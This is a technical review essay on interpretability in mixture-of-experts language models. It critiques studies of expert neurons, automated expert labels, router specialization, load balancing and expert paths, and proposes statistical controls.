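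Mixtral has 78% as many neurons as Qwen3-30B-A3B but scored noticeably lower, which is some evidence that neuron count doesn't fully explain the difference in scores. However, Qwen3 has 24 times as many experts, each with far fewer test tokens, so these biases also grow as routing gets sparser. The trend that Herbst and colleagues attribute to routing could come partly from having more experts to choose from.

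These problems are simple to fix. Researchers could pick the best expert with one set of tokens and report its score on another. They could also draw 32 experts at random and take the best of those, or train a one-neuron probe on every neuron in both models. For small k, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes a selection method that provably finds the best subset of the neurons it considers.

### The router's share of the score

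An expert's neurons only have to classify the tokens that the router sends to it, while a dense model's neurons have to handle all 5,000. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router coarsely filters the tokens and present this as deliberate, because they want to measure how the expert represents what it receives. They do not try to remove the filter's effect from the comparison with dense models.

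The filter can inflate F1 even if the neurons carry no information about the property. If a share p of the test tokens has the property, a probe that flags every token has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). That is 0.67 on the original sample, where half the tokens have the property. If 90% of the tokens routed to an expert are pronouns, the same probe scores 0.95 for the property "pronoun". Choosing the best expert out of a thousand favours such cases. They would also make the score almost the same at every k, which is the pattern that Herbst and colleagues interpret as a sign of dedicated neurons.

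It is unclear whether this happened, because Herbst and colleagues do not describe rebalancing the samples after the filter or report how balanced they were. A probe with k = 0, which uses no neurons and predicts only from the overall frequency, would show whether it did. If an expert's score barely rose between k = 0 and k = 1, its result would be due to the router.

The filter can also make the task harder. An expert that receives only mathematical LaTeX has to distinguish superscripts from subscripts and fractions, while a dense layer may get some of its negatives from easier text. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes the same problem in choosing examples for a politician probe. A neuron for people in general will look like a politician neuron if the negatives are random words, and so will a neuron for politics in general if every example is a person's name. To compare the two architectures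 fairly, researchers could test the dense model on the same tokens the router sent to the winning expert.

Recall also means something different in the two architectures. If an expert receives 20% of a concept's tokens and its best neuron detects 95% of those, its recall in the test is 0.95, but the neuron detects only 19% of the concept's tokens across all the text. The comparison doesn't count tokens sent to other experts as misses, though an analyst looking for every superscript would have to check those experts too.

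### Concepts nobody probed

A neuron that detects superscripts well may also respond to something else. F1 penalizes false alarms only on the negative examples that the researchers supplied, and the examples for the LaTeX concepts come from arXiv papers. A neuron that fired on every superscript and every line of Korean poetry could score perfectly if the sample contained no Korean poetry. This is why *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, which found seemingly dedicated neurons in ordinary dense models, warns that the method still can't support conclusive statements about monosemanticity.

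The probes also cover very few neurons. At k = 1, each probe uses only the best neuron for its concept, so the results describe at most 58 of OLMoE's 1,048,576 neurons, or about one in 18,000. Herbst and colleagues say they want to compare the upper bound of interpretability in each architecture, and the test is better suited to that than to describing a typical neuron. The test is also weak evidence about superposition, because neurons can become cleaner without features overlapping less.

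Herbst and colleagues do not claim that experts are entirely monosemantic. They write in their list of limitations that "Some degree of superposition likely remains and superposition between experts could also be possible."

A more direct test would be whether a few neurons account for most of an expert's output. Bistras and Johnson (2026) propose this test in *The Router Already Knows* but have not run it. An expert's output is a sum Σ hⱼwⱼ, where hⱼ is the activation of neuron j and wⱼ is the direction it writes. They suggest keeping only the four largest terms for each token and measuring how much of the output remains. If most of it remains, an analyst could follow the expert through a handful of neurons. Clean neurons would still be possible if little remained, since many could be active at once.

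Bistras and Johnson's own experiment used trained dictionaries, the tool that Herbst and colleagues hope to avoid. At one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which runs 8 of 128 experts per token, they gave each expert a sparse autoencoder with 512 latents, of which four could be active at a time. These dictionaries explained 51.8% of the variance in the experts' outputs. When they reassigned the dictionaries to experts at random for every sequence of text, the figure fell to 38.7%. Dictionaries therefore work better when each is tied to a single expert, which suggests that each expert's outputs have their own structure. Some of that structure comes from geometry, because each expert has 704 neurons and can write to at most 704 of the residual stream's 2,816 dimensions. Bistras and Johnson have not measured how much, nor have they tested whether people can interpret the latents.

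### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues next moved from neurons to experts, expecting clean neurons and coherent inputs to add up to a recognizable task. To find that task, they ran two million tokens of varied text through three MoE models in sequences of 32 tokens. They measured an expert's effect on each token by the size of what it adds to the residual stream:

gᵢ(x) · ‖Eᵢ(x)‖

This is better than using the router's weight gᵢ alone, since an expert can receive a high weight and still output almost nothing. The researchers scored each sequence by its highest-scoring token and kept the 40 highest-scoring sequences for each expert.

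A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, received 20 of these sequences, along with the next tokens that the expert most strongly promoted, and wrote a label of 3 to 12 words. The same model then judged whether the label fitted each of 20 new examples, ten from this expert and ten from others in the same layer. Herbst and colleagues did this for all experts in eight layers of OLMoE, three of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and three of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Most labels scored above 0.8, and those for Qwen3 often exceeded 0.9, while a judge that accepted every example would score 0.67.

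The labels describe what an expert does when its output is largest. OLMoE runs 8 of 64 experts per token, so an average expert processed about 250,000 of the two million tokens. Each label is based on the peaks of 20 sequences from the 40 where the expert's output peaked highest, and the ten positive test examples come from the same 40. If an expert did thirty different things and one of them produced its largest outputs, the label could describe only that one and still score perfectly. Testing the label on a random sample of all the tokens the expert processes would reveal the others.

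A label can also score well but name the wrong function. One OLMoE expert is labeled "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African", with a score of 0.88. Herbst and colleagues examined it more closely and concluded that it detects recurring letter patterns such as "iy", "az" and "aw", which are common in transliterated names. One of its strongest examples was the website name GuruFocus.com. An analyst who trusted the label would expect this expert to encode geographic information.

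Other labels are too vague to tell experts apart. About a third of the labels for experts in OLMoE's layer 1 begin with "Mid-word" and then list some combination of names, technical terms and suffixes. Such labels may be accurate, but they give an analyst little help in choosing which expert to examine first.

One low-scoring expert was labelled as completing common abbreviations, because "i.e." appeared in 11 of the 20 examples. The remaining examples included the beginnings of "Answers" and "jungle", file paths and web addresses. The label had perfect precision but a recall of only 0.3, for an F1 of 0.46. Herbst and colleagues attribute the low score to the labelling model, which based the label on the most frequent pattern. They may be right, but the method can't easily distinguish a bad description of a simple expert from a reasonable description of part of a complicated one.

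### The trigger-and-target test

A label that fits an expert's inputs may still misdescribe the expert's effect on the output. To test this, Herbst and colleagues picked ten random experts from each of three OLMoE layers and had Gemini write 20 short texts per expert from its label alone. Each text has a trigger word, where the expert should be active, and a target word, which the expert should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is "the" and the target is "room".

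They then used direct logit attribution to estimate how much each expert in the layer contributed to the target word's score. This technique projects an expert's output onto the direction that represents the target word in the model's final layer. In most cases, the expert with the matching label was the largest contributor or among the top eight. On control texts written for other experts, it was inactive in 80% of cases.

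Two of these figures are less impressive than they look. Only eight of the 64 experts run on any token and the rest contribute nothing, so any active expert that makes the target at all more likely is automatically in the top eight. For the control figure, a randomly chosen expert would be absent 87.5% of the time, so an absence rate of 80% is about what one would expect from almost any expert, though slightly low.

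The contrast between matched and control texts is still meaningful. The experts were consistently active on texts written from their own labels, far more often than the 12.5% expected by chance. So the labels do predict where an expert will be active on new text.

However, the test checks only whether an expert responds to what its label describes, not what else the expert responds to. It also measures only the expert's direct effect on the output and misses any effect through later layers. Herbst and colleagues recommend treating labels as tentative and checking them by removing the expert and observing what changes.

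### Narrow tasks

Based on the labels, Herbst and colleagues proposed that experts specialize in fine-grained tasks rather than broad subjects or individual words. They sort these tasks into four kinds: building words from fragments, continuing grammatical structures, supplying domain knowledge, and keeping formats valid. One expert in OLMoE's layer 15 closes the braces of LaTeX expressions. Another, in layer 14, completes role-playing game terms, promoting words such as "dungeon" and "raid". An expert in Qwen3 responds to Iran's administrative geography.

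They also measured specialization without labels, over a million tokens. They grouped the model's vocabulary into clusters of related tokens, such as words about bees, and recorded how often an expert promoted tokens from each cluster. If P is that distribution for one expert, Q is the average for its layer and M is the midpoint (P + Q)/2, the score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

S = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

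where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. A score of 0 means that the expert is the same as the layer average, and 1 means that the two have no clusters in common. The researchers calculated the same score for the tokens that the router sends to the expert.

| Expert in OLMoE | Input score, 5,000 clusters | Output score, 10 clusters | Output score, 5,000 clusters |
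| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LaTeX braces | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing games | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |

Both experts receive a fairly ordinary mix of tokens and promote an unusual mix, but the difference appears only when the clusters are small. This pattern holds across experts in the late layers, which supports the claim that they perform narrow tasks. This evidence is stronger than the labels in one respect, because it covers ordinary tokens as well as those that produce the strongest activations.

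The score doesn't rule out other activity, though. Suppose that 62% of the time an expert promotes tokens from a niche that the rest of the layer never touches, and otherwise behaves like the average expert. Its score would be about 0.42, the same as the role-playing expert's. More importantly, the score measures how far an expert is from the average, not whether it specializes in one thing. An expert that promoted chess terms on half its tokens and cheeses on the other half would score about as high as one devoted entirely to chess.

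Some of the labels read like lists of unrelated tasks. One expert in layer 13 "Predicts video game mechanics, music structures, or academic study components", and one in layer 11 handles line breaks and tokens in spiritual, astrological or patent-related text. Lasy and colleagues expect that experts in general hold such bundles of narrow features.

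## What the router sends to one expert

Lasy and colleagues describe two hypotheses about which tokens a router sends to an expert. Both refer to micro-domains, their term for fine-grained categories of text such as anatomy or C preprocessor directives. The domain specialization hypothesis holds that an expert receives similar micro-domains that all fall under one subject. They favour the superposed specialization hypothesis, in which an expert's micro-domains have no common subject. One expert they describe processes preprocessor directives as well as text about herbs and spices.

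If most experts are like that one, a short label can't cover everything an expert does, however clean its neurons are.

### Why a router might mix subjects

Lasy and colleagues give two arguments for expecting mixed experts. One starts from the toy-model finding that features interfere little if they rarely coincide, and extends it to routers. Suppose there are two experts with one dimension each, anatomy and disease coincide in a fifth of medical tokens, and chess openings and endgames coincide in a fifth of chess tokens. If the router sends medical tokens to one expert and chess tokens to the other, the features in each expert interfere on a fifth of its tokens. If it instead puts anatomy with openings and disease with endgames, the features in each expert never interfere because they never coincide. Training should therefore favour a router that gives each expert unlike inputs, and the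 expert can apply a separate computation to each kind.

A drawback of this arrangement, which the argument leaves out, is that a token about both anatomy and disease needs both experts. OLMoE can run both, but they take up two of the eight experts it runs for each token. The toy networks with experts don't show whether this drawback outweighs the benefit, because their features occur independently of each other.

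The other argument concerns the load-balancing loss, which Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, write as

L = N Σ fᵢpᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of a batch's tokens that go to expert i, and pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives that expert. Take four experts, one of which runs per token, and a router that confidently sends code, law, mathematics and fiction to one expert each. In a batch with equal amounts of all four, every f and p is 1/4, so L = 4 × 4 × 1/16 = 1, the value for perfectly even use. In a batch of nothing but code, one expert has f = p = 1, and L = 4, the highest possible value. The same router is ideal on the mixed batch and as bad as it can be on the other. If most batches contain one subject, the loss pushes the router to scatter that subject over all the experts, and each expert ends up with a piece of every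 subject.

Qiu and colleagues tested this by training MoE models with up to 43 billion parameters. Common training software calculates the loss separately on each processor's share of the data, often just a few sequences from a single domain. With that method, the models used their experts about equally often on every subject, and no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15. When the researchers pooled the frequencies over the whole batch, many experts had frequencies above 0.2 on mathematics. Several kinds of Chinese text often used the same experts, few of which were used often for code.

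Pooling also improved the models' predictions. In the smallest model, it lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 8.17 to 8.04. As a control, the researchers calculated the loss on a random sample of tokens from the whole batch, no larger than one processor's share, and perplexity also reached 8.04. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from the variety of the tokens rather than their number. Engineers can reduce some of the mixing by changing how they calculate one term of the loss. The experts may still be mixed on a finer scale, since an expert that often runs on mathematics can have other uses too.

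It is less clear that load balancing explains the two models that Lasy and colleagues studied, OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b. The latter is an open model from OpenAI that runs 4 of 32 experts per token. They point out that OLMoE's batches contain 4 million tokens, less than a millionth of its training data, and that OpenAI has not reported the batch size for gpt-oss-20b. But 4 million tokens is about a thousand sequences of the length that Qiu and colleagues used, as many as in their largest pooled batches. The argument therefore applies to OLMoE only if its developers calculated the load-balancing loss on much smaller pieces of each batch.

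### Counting the subjects in an expert

To find out which hypothesis fits trained models, Lasy and colleagues used SAE latents as stand-ins for micro-domains. Their test has four steps.

1. For each token, compute the expert's margin, mᵢ = hᵢ − τᵢ. Here hᵢ is the router's score for expert i, and τᵢ is the score it has to beat to be among the k selected experts.
2. Estimate how much each active latent contributes to the margin, as its strength times the dot product of its direction with the gradient of mᵢ. Keep the positive contributions, average them over the tokens that the expert receives, and subtract the average over the tokens that it doesn't.
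3. Rank the latents by this difference, assign each latent to at most one expert, and keep the top 20 for each expert.
4. Have a language model describe every latent, convert the descriptions to vectors with a sentence-embedding model, and sort them into about 50 clusters. Count the clusters that contain at least one of the expert's 20 latents.

They report the counts for the deepest layer they tested in each model. The average was 11.3 clusters for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE. They take the domain hypothesis to predict a count of 1. If the latents fell into 50 equal clusters at random, the expected count would be

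50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

Drawing 20 latents at random from only 15 of the 50 clusters would give a count of about 11.3. So each expert clearly mixes subjects, but from a limited range. Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that experts retain some thematic coherence.

Their prediction of 1 for a coherent expert is too strict. In both models, an average expert processes an eighth of all tokens. If the 50 clusters were equally common in text and each token belonged to one of them, that share would span about six clusters, even if all six were about medicine. The count also ignores the distance between clusters, so six medical clusters count the same as six unrelated ones. The observed counts are still well above six, which is evidence against purely coherent experts, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 1 and 11.

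The figure for chance is also uncertain because real clusters vary in size. If five large clusters held 60% of the latents, randomly chosen latents would fall into only about 12 clusters on average, hardly more than the experts' latents do. The experts would then be less coherent than they appear. Shuffling the actual latents among the experts and recounting the clusters would give the right baseline.

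The rule that each latent belongs to at most one expert could inflate the counts. A chemistry latent may help to select several of OLMoE's active experts, but the rule assigns it to only one. An expert that ranked second on every chemistry latent would be assigned none of them, and weaker, more miscellaneous latents would fill its list. Repeating the test without the rule would show how much this matters. The count also gives all 20 latents equal weight, so an expert used 95% of the time for one cluster and the rest of the time for ten others would score 11.

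Other choices affect what the test can detect. The SAEs read the residual stream before the layer's attention step, while the router reads it afterwards, so the latents miss whatever attention adds. At the OLMoE layer in the test, the SAE also leaves 22% of the variance unexplained, the most of the four OLMoE layers that Lasy and colleagues examined. The sentence-embedding model groups descriptions by similar wording, so it could split up latents that reflect a single job. For example, an expert that closed brackets in legal citations, Python and LaTeX would do one job, but its latents could fall into three clusters.

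Another check uses neither SAEs nor embeddings. Lasy and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens from the Pile, a public text collection divided by source, through gpt-oss-20b. For each expert and each of 16 sources, such as GitHub and PubMed, they divided the source's share of the expert's tokens by the source's share of all the text. A ratio of 1 means that the source is neither over- nor under-represented among the expert's tokens. For an expert that receives an average number of tokens, the ratio would be 8 if it received every token from a source. Some experts had ratios far from 1, but most ratios were close to 1 in early, middle and late layers. This rules out a division of labour by source but, as Lasy and colleagues point out, not one by syntax or any other property that occurs in all 16 sources.

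They also cite the number of latents needed to predict routing. At one layer of gpt-oss-20b, a classifier that used only the strongest latent on each token scored 0.28, and one that used 128 scored 0.79. This is weaker evidence for mixed experts, because many features of a single token could influence its routing even if the expert had a single subject.

### Describing the router's choices in words

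RouterInterp, the method that gives the paper its name, uses 45 latents to describe each expert. For each latent, a language model receives passages where the latent is active, some in which the router selects the expert and some in which it doesn't. The model then writes a single description of the expert that covers all the distinct patterns. A second model receives this description and 100 new passages, 15 of which contain tokens that went to the expert, and picks the passages that fit. In a small check with 150 examples, the second model's answers matched those of human raters 86% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 81% of the time.

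Lasy and colleagues used average F1 to compare RouterInterp with a list of the 100 tokens that most often go to an expert, and with the labelling method of Herbst and colleagues.

| Basis for the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepting every passage | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Labels from the expert's largest outputs | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

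RouterInterp outperforms the token list by about 65% on gpt-oss-20b. In an earlier abstract, Lasy and colleagues reported a 77% advantage over prior methods, so the size of the gain is not yet settled.

Much of the router's behaviour remains unexplained. RouterInterp averaged 0.47 precision and 0.64 recall on gpt-oss-20b. At those rates, the judge would find about 10 of the 15 passages that involved the expert and wrongly accept about 11 of the other 85.

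Some of the loss seems to occur when the model puts the latents into words. Classifiers that read the active latents directly predicted routing with an F1 of 0.73 at one layer of gpt-oss-20b and 0.74 at one layer of OLMoE. These scores are for individual tokens, so they are only roughly comparable with the table. But the latents are also an incomplete guide to routing. At layer 16 of gpt-oss-20b, where the SAE reconstructs the stream worst, the score dropped to 0.44, lower than the 0.56 for a classifier that read the 128 largest raw entries of the stream.

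Longer descriptions score higher, but with diminishing returns. Increasing the number of latents from 25 to 45 added about 90 tokens to the average description and 0.03 to its score. A good description of an expert is therefore a long list of alternatives.

Lasy and colleagues take the failure of simpler descriptions as further evidence for mixed experts. Summaries of frequent token pairs were too narrow, with a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.59, while summaries of whole passages were too broad, with 0.30 and 0.81. Only descriptions organized by latent improved both precision and recall. We would expect this if experts had many separate uses, since a summary would have to omit some of them or become vague. But an expert with a single function that applies across subjects could produce the same results.

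Their most detailed example, an expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, is consistent with that possibility. It responds to injuries, electronic components, the ends of brand names, and punctuation in code and citations. Several of the highlighted tokens are pieces of longer words, such as "bruis", "haemat" and "rect" (from "rectifiers"). A single job, completing uncommon words, could explain some of these subjects but not the punctuation. Lasy and colleagues ask whether experts group tokens by content or by the processing they need, and leave the question to future work.

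### Similar tokens, similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that specialization comes from the residual stream and owes nothing special to the router. The router multiplies a token's vector h by a matrix P to get one score per expert. Let Π be the projection onto the few directions in which token vectors vary most. For any two tokens i and j,

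‖Phᵢ − Phⱼ‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ · ‖Π(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖

The left side is the difference between the two tokens' scores. On the right, ‖PΠ‖ is the most the router can stretch a difference in the main directions, and the last term covers the other directions. If that term is small, two tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores.

Wang and colleagues checked this in a middle layer of five trained models, comparing every pair of tokens within 16 sequences of web text. Pairs with similar vectors consistently had similar scores, while pairs with different vectors only sometimes did. Comparisons between whole sequences gave much the same result. Web pages and mathematical texts tended to differ in both their vectors and their experts. This explains how experts can appear to specialize in domains even though the router isn't given domain labels.

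Their abstract calls similarity in hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" for similar expert use, but these results support only sufficiency. Suppose the router scores an expert as a + b, where a is the strength of a spice feature and b is the strength of a preprocessor feature. The vectors for a token with only the spice feature, (1, 0), and a token with only the preprocessor feature, (0, 1), are at right angles, yet both tokens score 1. A linear router can therefore combine two unrelated features in one expert, as superposed specialization requires. Linearity doesn't force the router to do this, so we can't use linearity to decide between the hypotheses.

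The bound also applies to scores, but the router selects experts by their ranking. Wang and colleagues kept only the 1,200 strongest of the 2,048 directions in the tokens' vectors. The top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. Small differences between vectors can therefore decide which experts fill the lower ranks, which makes those selections harder to explain.

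If routing follows the geometry of the stream, experts may reveal little that an analyst couldn't get from the stream directly. One researcher who had trained several MoE designs in search of interpretable experts wrote in an informal online comment that individual experts didn't seem to specialize in anything that k-means wouldn't find. K-means is a standard algorithm that sorts vectors into groups around k centres. The researcher added that experts did differ from the hidden states, because they picked out more abstract functions and left longer-lasting properties, such as the language of the text, in the residual stream. The comment gives no measurements, so it is weak evidence for both claims, but it suggests a useful control: running the cluster count on k-means groups as well as on experts.

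The commenter's qualification is consistent with a theoretical result about load balancing. Wang and colleagues write each token's vector in a batch as μ + ξ, where μ is common to all the tokens and ξ is different for each. They show that, when the router's scores are small, a simplified load-balancing loss is lowest if μ adds the same amount to every expert's score. Only differences between scores affect which experts are selected, so μ then has no effect on the selection. In a batch of French text, μ would include whatever marks the text as French. The loss would train the router to sort tokens by how they differ from the rest of the batch instead of by language. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may explain why Qiu and colleagues saw so little specialization with small batches.

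The evidence for this effect in trained models is confounded by other differences between the models. Wang and colleagues found that the router suppressed the shared direction in gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which were trained with a load-balancing loss, but found no such pattern in Moonlight and Trinity Mini, which were trained without one. Moonlight and Trinity Mini also used a different optimizer, which could change the geometry by itself.

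In another experiment, Wang and colleagues took solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition mathematics problems and ran them through three MoE models. They compared the sets of experts that handled 80% of the tokens in each solution. Two different models' solutions to the same problem shared about 60% of these experts, roughly the same as one model's solutions to two different problems. Which model wrote the solution therefore influenced routing about as much as the problem did. This also makes it harder to label experts by subject, but all the texts were mathematics, and experts that performed narrow grammatical or notational tasks would give the same result.

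Experts may also behave differently when a model generates text than when it processes a prompt. In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, an exam question and a passage about Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts as the model processed them, but the patterns diverged once it began to answer. Removing 20 of the 32 experts from the last two layers raised the loss on prompts by less than 10%, but did much more damage on generated answers. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model's fixed answer format, and a non-reasoning model did not show a comparable collapse. The labels and cluster counts come from text given to the models as input, so they may not capture what experts do during generation.

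### How a clear label can fit a mixed expert

Most of the expert labels that Herbst and colleagues generated scored above 0.8. When Lasy and colleagues applied the same labelling method to OLMoE, the average score was 0.31. Much of this difference comes from the tests rather than the experts. The original test had equal numbers of positive and negative examples. On such a test, a label that matches 80% of the positives and 20% of the negatives has an F1 of 0.80. With 15 positives and 85 negatives, the same label matches 12 positives and 17 negatives, and its F1 falls to 0.55. This change in proportions accounts for about half of the drop. The judge in the later test was also stricter, accepting a passage only if the context of a highlighted token fitted the label.

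The rest of the difference probably comes from the tokens each test used. Herbst and colleagues took their positive examples from the passages where an expert's output was largest, while Lasy and colleagues took theirs from everything the router sent to the expert. In the later test, 19% of the OLMoE labels were so narrow that they scored zero.

Suppose an expert receives 250,000 tokens. Its output has size 10 on 5,000 of them, all closing braces in LaTeX, and size 2 on the other 245,000, which cover thirty subjects. The label "closing braces in LaTeX" fits all the strongest examples, but it covers only 2% of the expert's tokens and about 9% of its total output. An analyst can use the label to find the expert that closes LaTeX braces, but it describes very little of what would change if the expert were removed.

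Lasy and colleagues apply the same reasoning to other findings of apparent specialization. In the studies they mention, researchers removed half of a model's experts with little loss of performance on code, found experts that favour particular languages, and switched refusals on and off through a small set of experts. They argue that such results show that an expert takes part in a task but don't rule out that it takes part in many others.

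Routing has the opposite weakness and can exaggerate how mixed an expert is. The router may select an expert that then adds almost nothing to the residual stream, and the load-balancing loss makes this more likely. A test of routing counts these tokens fully, although the expert hardly affects the model's output on them. A fairer count would weight each token by the size of the expert's output. If this removed most of an expert's 11 clusters, its label would be close to a full description.

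An expert's neurons can be clean whether the router sends it one kind of input or a mixture. An OLMoE expert has 1,024 neurons, enough to give each of the 45 latents in its description more than 20 of its own. Lasy and colleagues likewise write that an expert could represent its features cleanly even if the routing is polysemantic. The domain comparison by Zhou and colleagues also suggests some separation inside mixed experts.

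However, clean neurons would weaken the interference argument for mixed experts. According to that argument, sending spices and preprocessor directives to the same expert helps because the two can share neurons without interfering with each other. If each had its own neurons, there would be little interference to avoid, and load balancing would be the more likely cause of the mixing. The probing results cover too few neurons to settle this. A direct test would check whether, in an expert with two unrelated uses, the neurons that contribute most to one also contribute most to the other.

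## Functions spread over several experts

If a router sends spices and preprocessor directives to the same expert, an analyst can't tell from that expert alone which of the two a token belongs to. The experts that the token is routed to at earlier and later layers might show which. Lasy and colleagues suggest that sets or sequences of experts may be easier to interpret than single ones. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey go further in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*. They accept that individual experts are polysemantic and argue that the natural unit of interpretation is the expert path, the sequence of experts that process a token across layers.

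### What the router can read

A router's scores are a linear function Rh of the token's vector h, so Ye and colleagues can calculate exactly which part of h affects the scores.

1. Factor the matrix by singular value decomposition, R = UΣVᵀ, and keep the columns of V that have non-zero singular values. These columns span every direction in which a change to h can change a score.
2. Project the vector onto those directions to get the visible part, h_vis = VVᵀh.
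3. Subtract to get the blind part, h_blind = h − h_vis.

Since Rh_blind = 0, deleting the blind part would not change any score. In gpt-oss-20b, the visible part has at most 32 of the stream's 2,880 dimensions, one for each expert.

Unlike a sparse autoencoder, the method needs no training, but the directions it separates can still carry overlapping information. Ye and colleagues trained probes to predict the top-ranked expert from the blind part alone, and the probes were correct about 67% of the time. The blind part can't influence the router's choice, so it must contain features that correlate with what the router uses.

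The same probes suggest that each layer sorts tokens by something different. The visible part predicts the current layer's top expert almost perfectly, as expected, but the next layer's top expert only about 35% of the time. The blind part predicts the next layer's top expert 65–75% of the time. Ye and colleagues conclude that the experts repeatedly turn content that one router ignored into the signal that the next router reads. They also conclude that a single routing choice is coarse because it depends mostly on a few strong dimensions. In OLMoE, a probe that reads 40 of the 2,048 dimensions identifies the top expert out of 64 about half the time.

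They then looked for surface properties of the text. In all six models, the blind part contained more information about a token's language, identity and position than the visible part did, especially in the middle layers. This is hard to interpret because the two parts differ in size. In gpt-oss-20b the blind part has 89 times as many dimensions, so any random slice of 32 dimensions would probably contain less about language than the remainder. Ye and colleagues don't report a comparison with random slices. However, *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) independently supports the language result. It compares routing between languages directly and finds it most similar in the middle layers for all nine language pairs it plots, while early and late layers route languages differently.

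### Same token, different paths

Ye and colleagues' clearest example is the colon. They plotted 500 paths of the token ":" through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, using only the top-ranked expert at each layer. Some of the colons came from Python type annotations, some introduced a list or explanation, and some separated hours from minutes. The paths for these three uses form visibly different bundles. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) found in *What MoE Routing Controls* that the three uses went to different experts at 26 of the 32 layers they examined. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports a similar result for a model with 1,024 experts per layer, where 86% of the experts that process "bank" differ between river and finance contexts.

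Attention mixes the context into a token's vector before the router reads it, so a dense model would also represent the three colons differently. The MoE model adds a discrete record of the difference, a list of expert numbers that an analyst can read without training anything.

Ye and colleagues also looked for different tokens that share a path. They ran about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish through gpt-oss-20b and grouped those with the same top-ranked expert at every layer from 8 to 16. One group contains "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contains "cholesterol", "sugar", the Chinese term for blood lipids and the Spanish word for fat. A third contains "Adidas", "McDonald" and the Chinese name of Lenovo.

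Ye and colleagues chose the band of layers where the visible part contains the least information about surface features. Longer paths that included the early layers would probably split these groups by language. Ye and colleagues write that thousands of other groups are similarly coherent, but they don't score random samples of paths and single experts to compare them. The claim that paths are monosemantic while experts are polysemantic therefore lacks a direct test.

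### Why so many paths look pure

Nine layers with 32 experts each allow 32⁹, or about 3.5 × 10¹³, different paths, which is 3.5 million for every token in the sample. If each token had its own group, every group would be perfectly pure but the grouping would explain nothing, so much of the coherence could come from how finely the paths divide the tokens.

This can happen with far fewer groups than one per token. Suppose text contains 30 equally common subjects, and a token's expert at any one layer is only weak evidence of its subject, doubling the odds of one subject against each of the others. That subject then makes up 2/31 of the expert's tokens, or 6.5%. If the evidence from nine layers is independent and points to the same subject, the odds multiply to 512 to 1 against each alternative, and the subject makes up 512/541 of the tokens on that path, or 95%. Ye and colleagues mean this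 kind of composition when they say that coarse choices combine into precise ones. But a path can therefore be nearly pure even though every expert on it is almost completely mixed.

Chance doesn't explain the shared paths, because if each token's nine experts were chosen at random, 10 million tokens would produce only one or two pairs with the same path. Tokens share a path because their vectors are similar at nine layers in a row, as Wang and colleagues would predict from the router's linearity. For the same reason, any rule that divided the stream into 32 regions at each of nine layers would tend to group similar tokens. Replacing the trained routers with random matrices and regrouping the same tokens would show how much of the coherence comes from what the routers learned.

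Ye and colleagues controlled for fineness, though not with random routers. They used k-means to sort tokens into 32 clusters at each layer, once by the visible part of the vector, once by the blind part and once by the whole vector. They then grouped tokens with the same sequence of clusters over layers 8–16. From each version they sampled 100 groups, discarded those that an automated judge rated uninterpretable, and counted the different tokens among ten examples.

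| Basis for the clusters | Groups judged interpretable | Different tokens among ten examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visible part | at least 95% | 4.3 |
| Blind part | at least 95% | 1.1 |
| Whole vector | at least 95% | 1.4 |

Almost every group passed in all three versions, as one would expect if fine division alone made groups look pure. The last column shows that groups based on the blind part mostly repeat a single token, while groups based on the visible part contain several words with something in common. The paper's abstract calls the visible groups "substantially more monosemantic", but in the experiment they were more varied and passed at about the same rate, so "more abstract" would be more accurate.

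This result does not fully support the claim about paths. The groups come from k-means, not from the router's actual choices. A random 32-dimensional slice might also make different words look alike, since it would drop most of the detail that identifies a token. The judge's pass rate on random collections of tokens would also be useful, because a lenient judge could accept nearly anything.

Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) meet the same difficulty at a larger scale in *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*. A model with 24 layers of 16 experts has about 10²⁹ possible paths, and they report that tokens cluster into a small fraction of them. Some clustering is unavoidable, since their 7 million tokens could occupy at most 7 million paths. They measured the entropy of the paths at 22.20 bits for ordinary routing, compared with log₂(7,000,000), or about 22.7 bits, if every token had its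 own path. If their figure comes from counting complete paths, it is equivalent to 4.8 million equally common paths, or fewer than two tokens per path. The common paths they illustrate have recognizable functions, such as punctuation, people's names, and verbs of speech like "said" and "explained", but most paths would be too rare to label.

The model may not need all these distinctions. Gu and colleagues trained a variant in which neighbouring layers share a router, identified its most common paths after 5,000 training steps, and continued training with only those paths allowed. The model averaged 48.7% on eight benchmarks without the restriction, 48.9% with 500 paths, and 46.2% with ten. An analyst could read through a list of 500 paths. But the benchmarks are not very sensitive to routing, since a separate model with a frozen random router still averaged 45.1%. Nobody has shown that a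 model trained in the usual way could work with so few paths.

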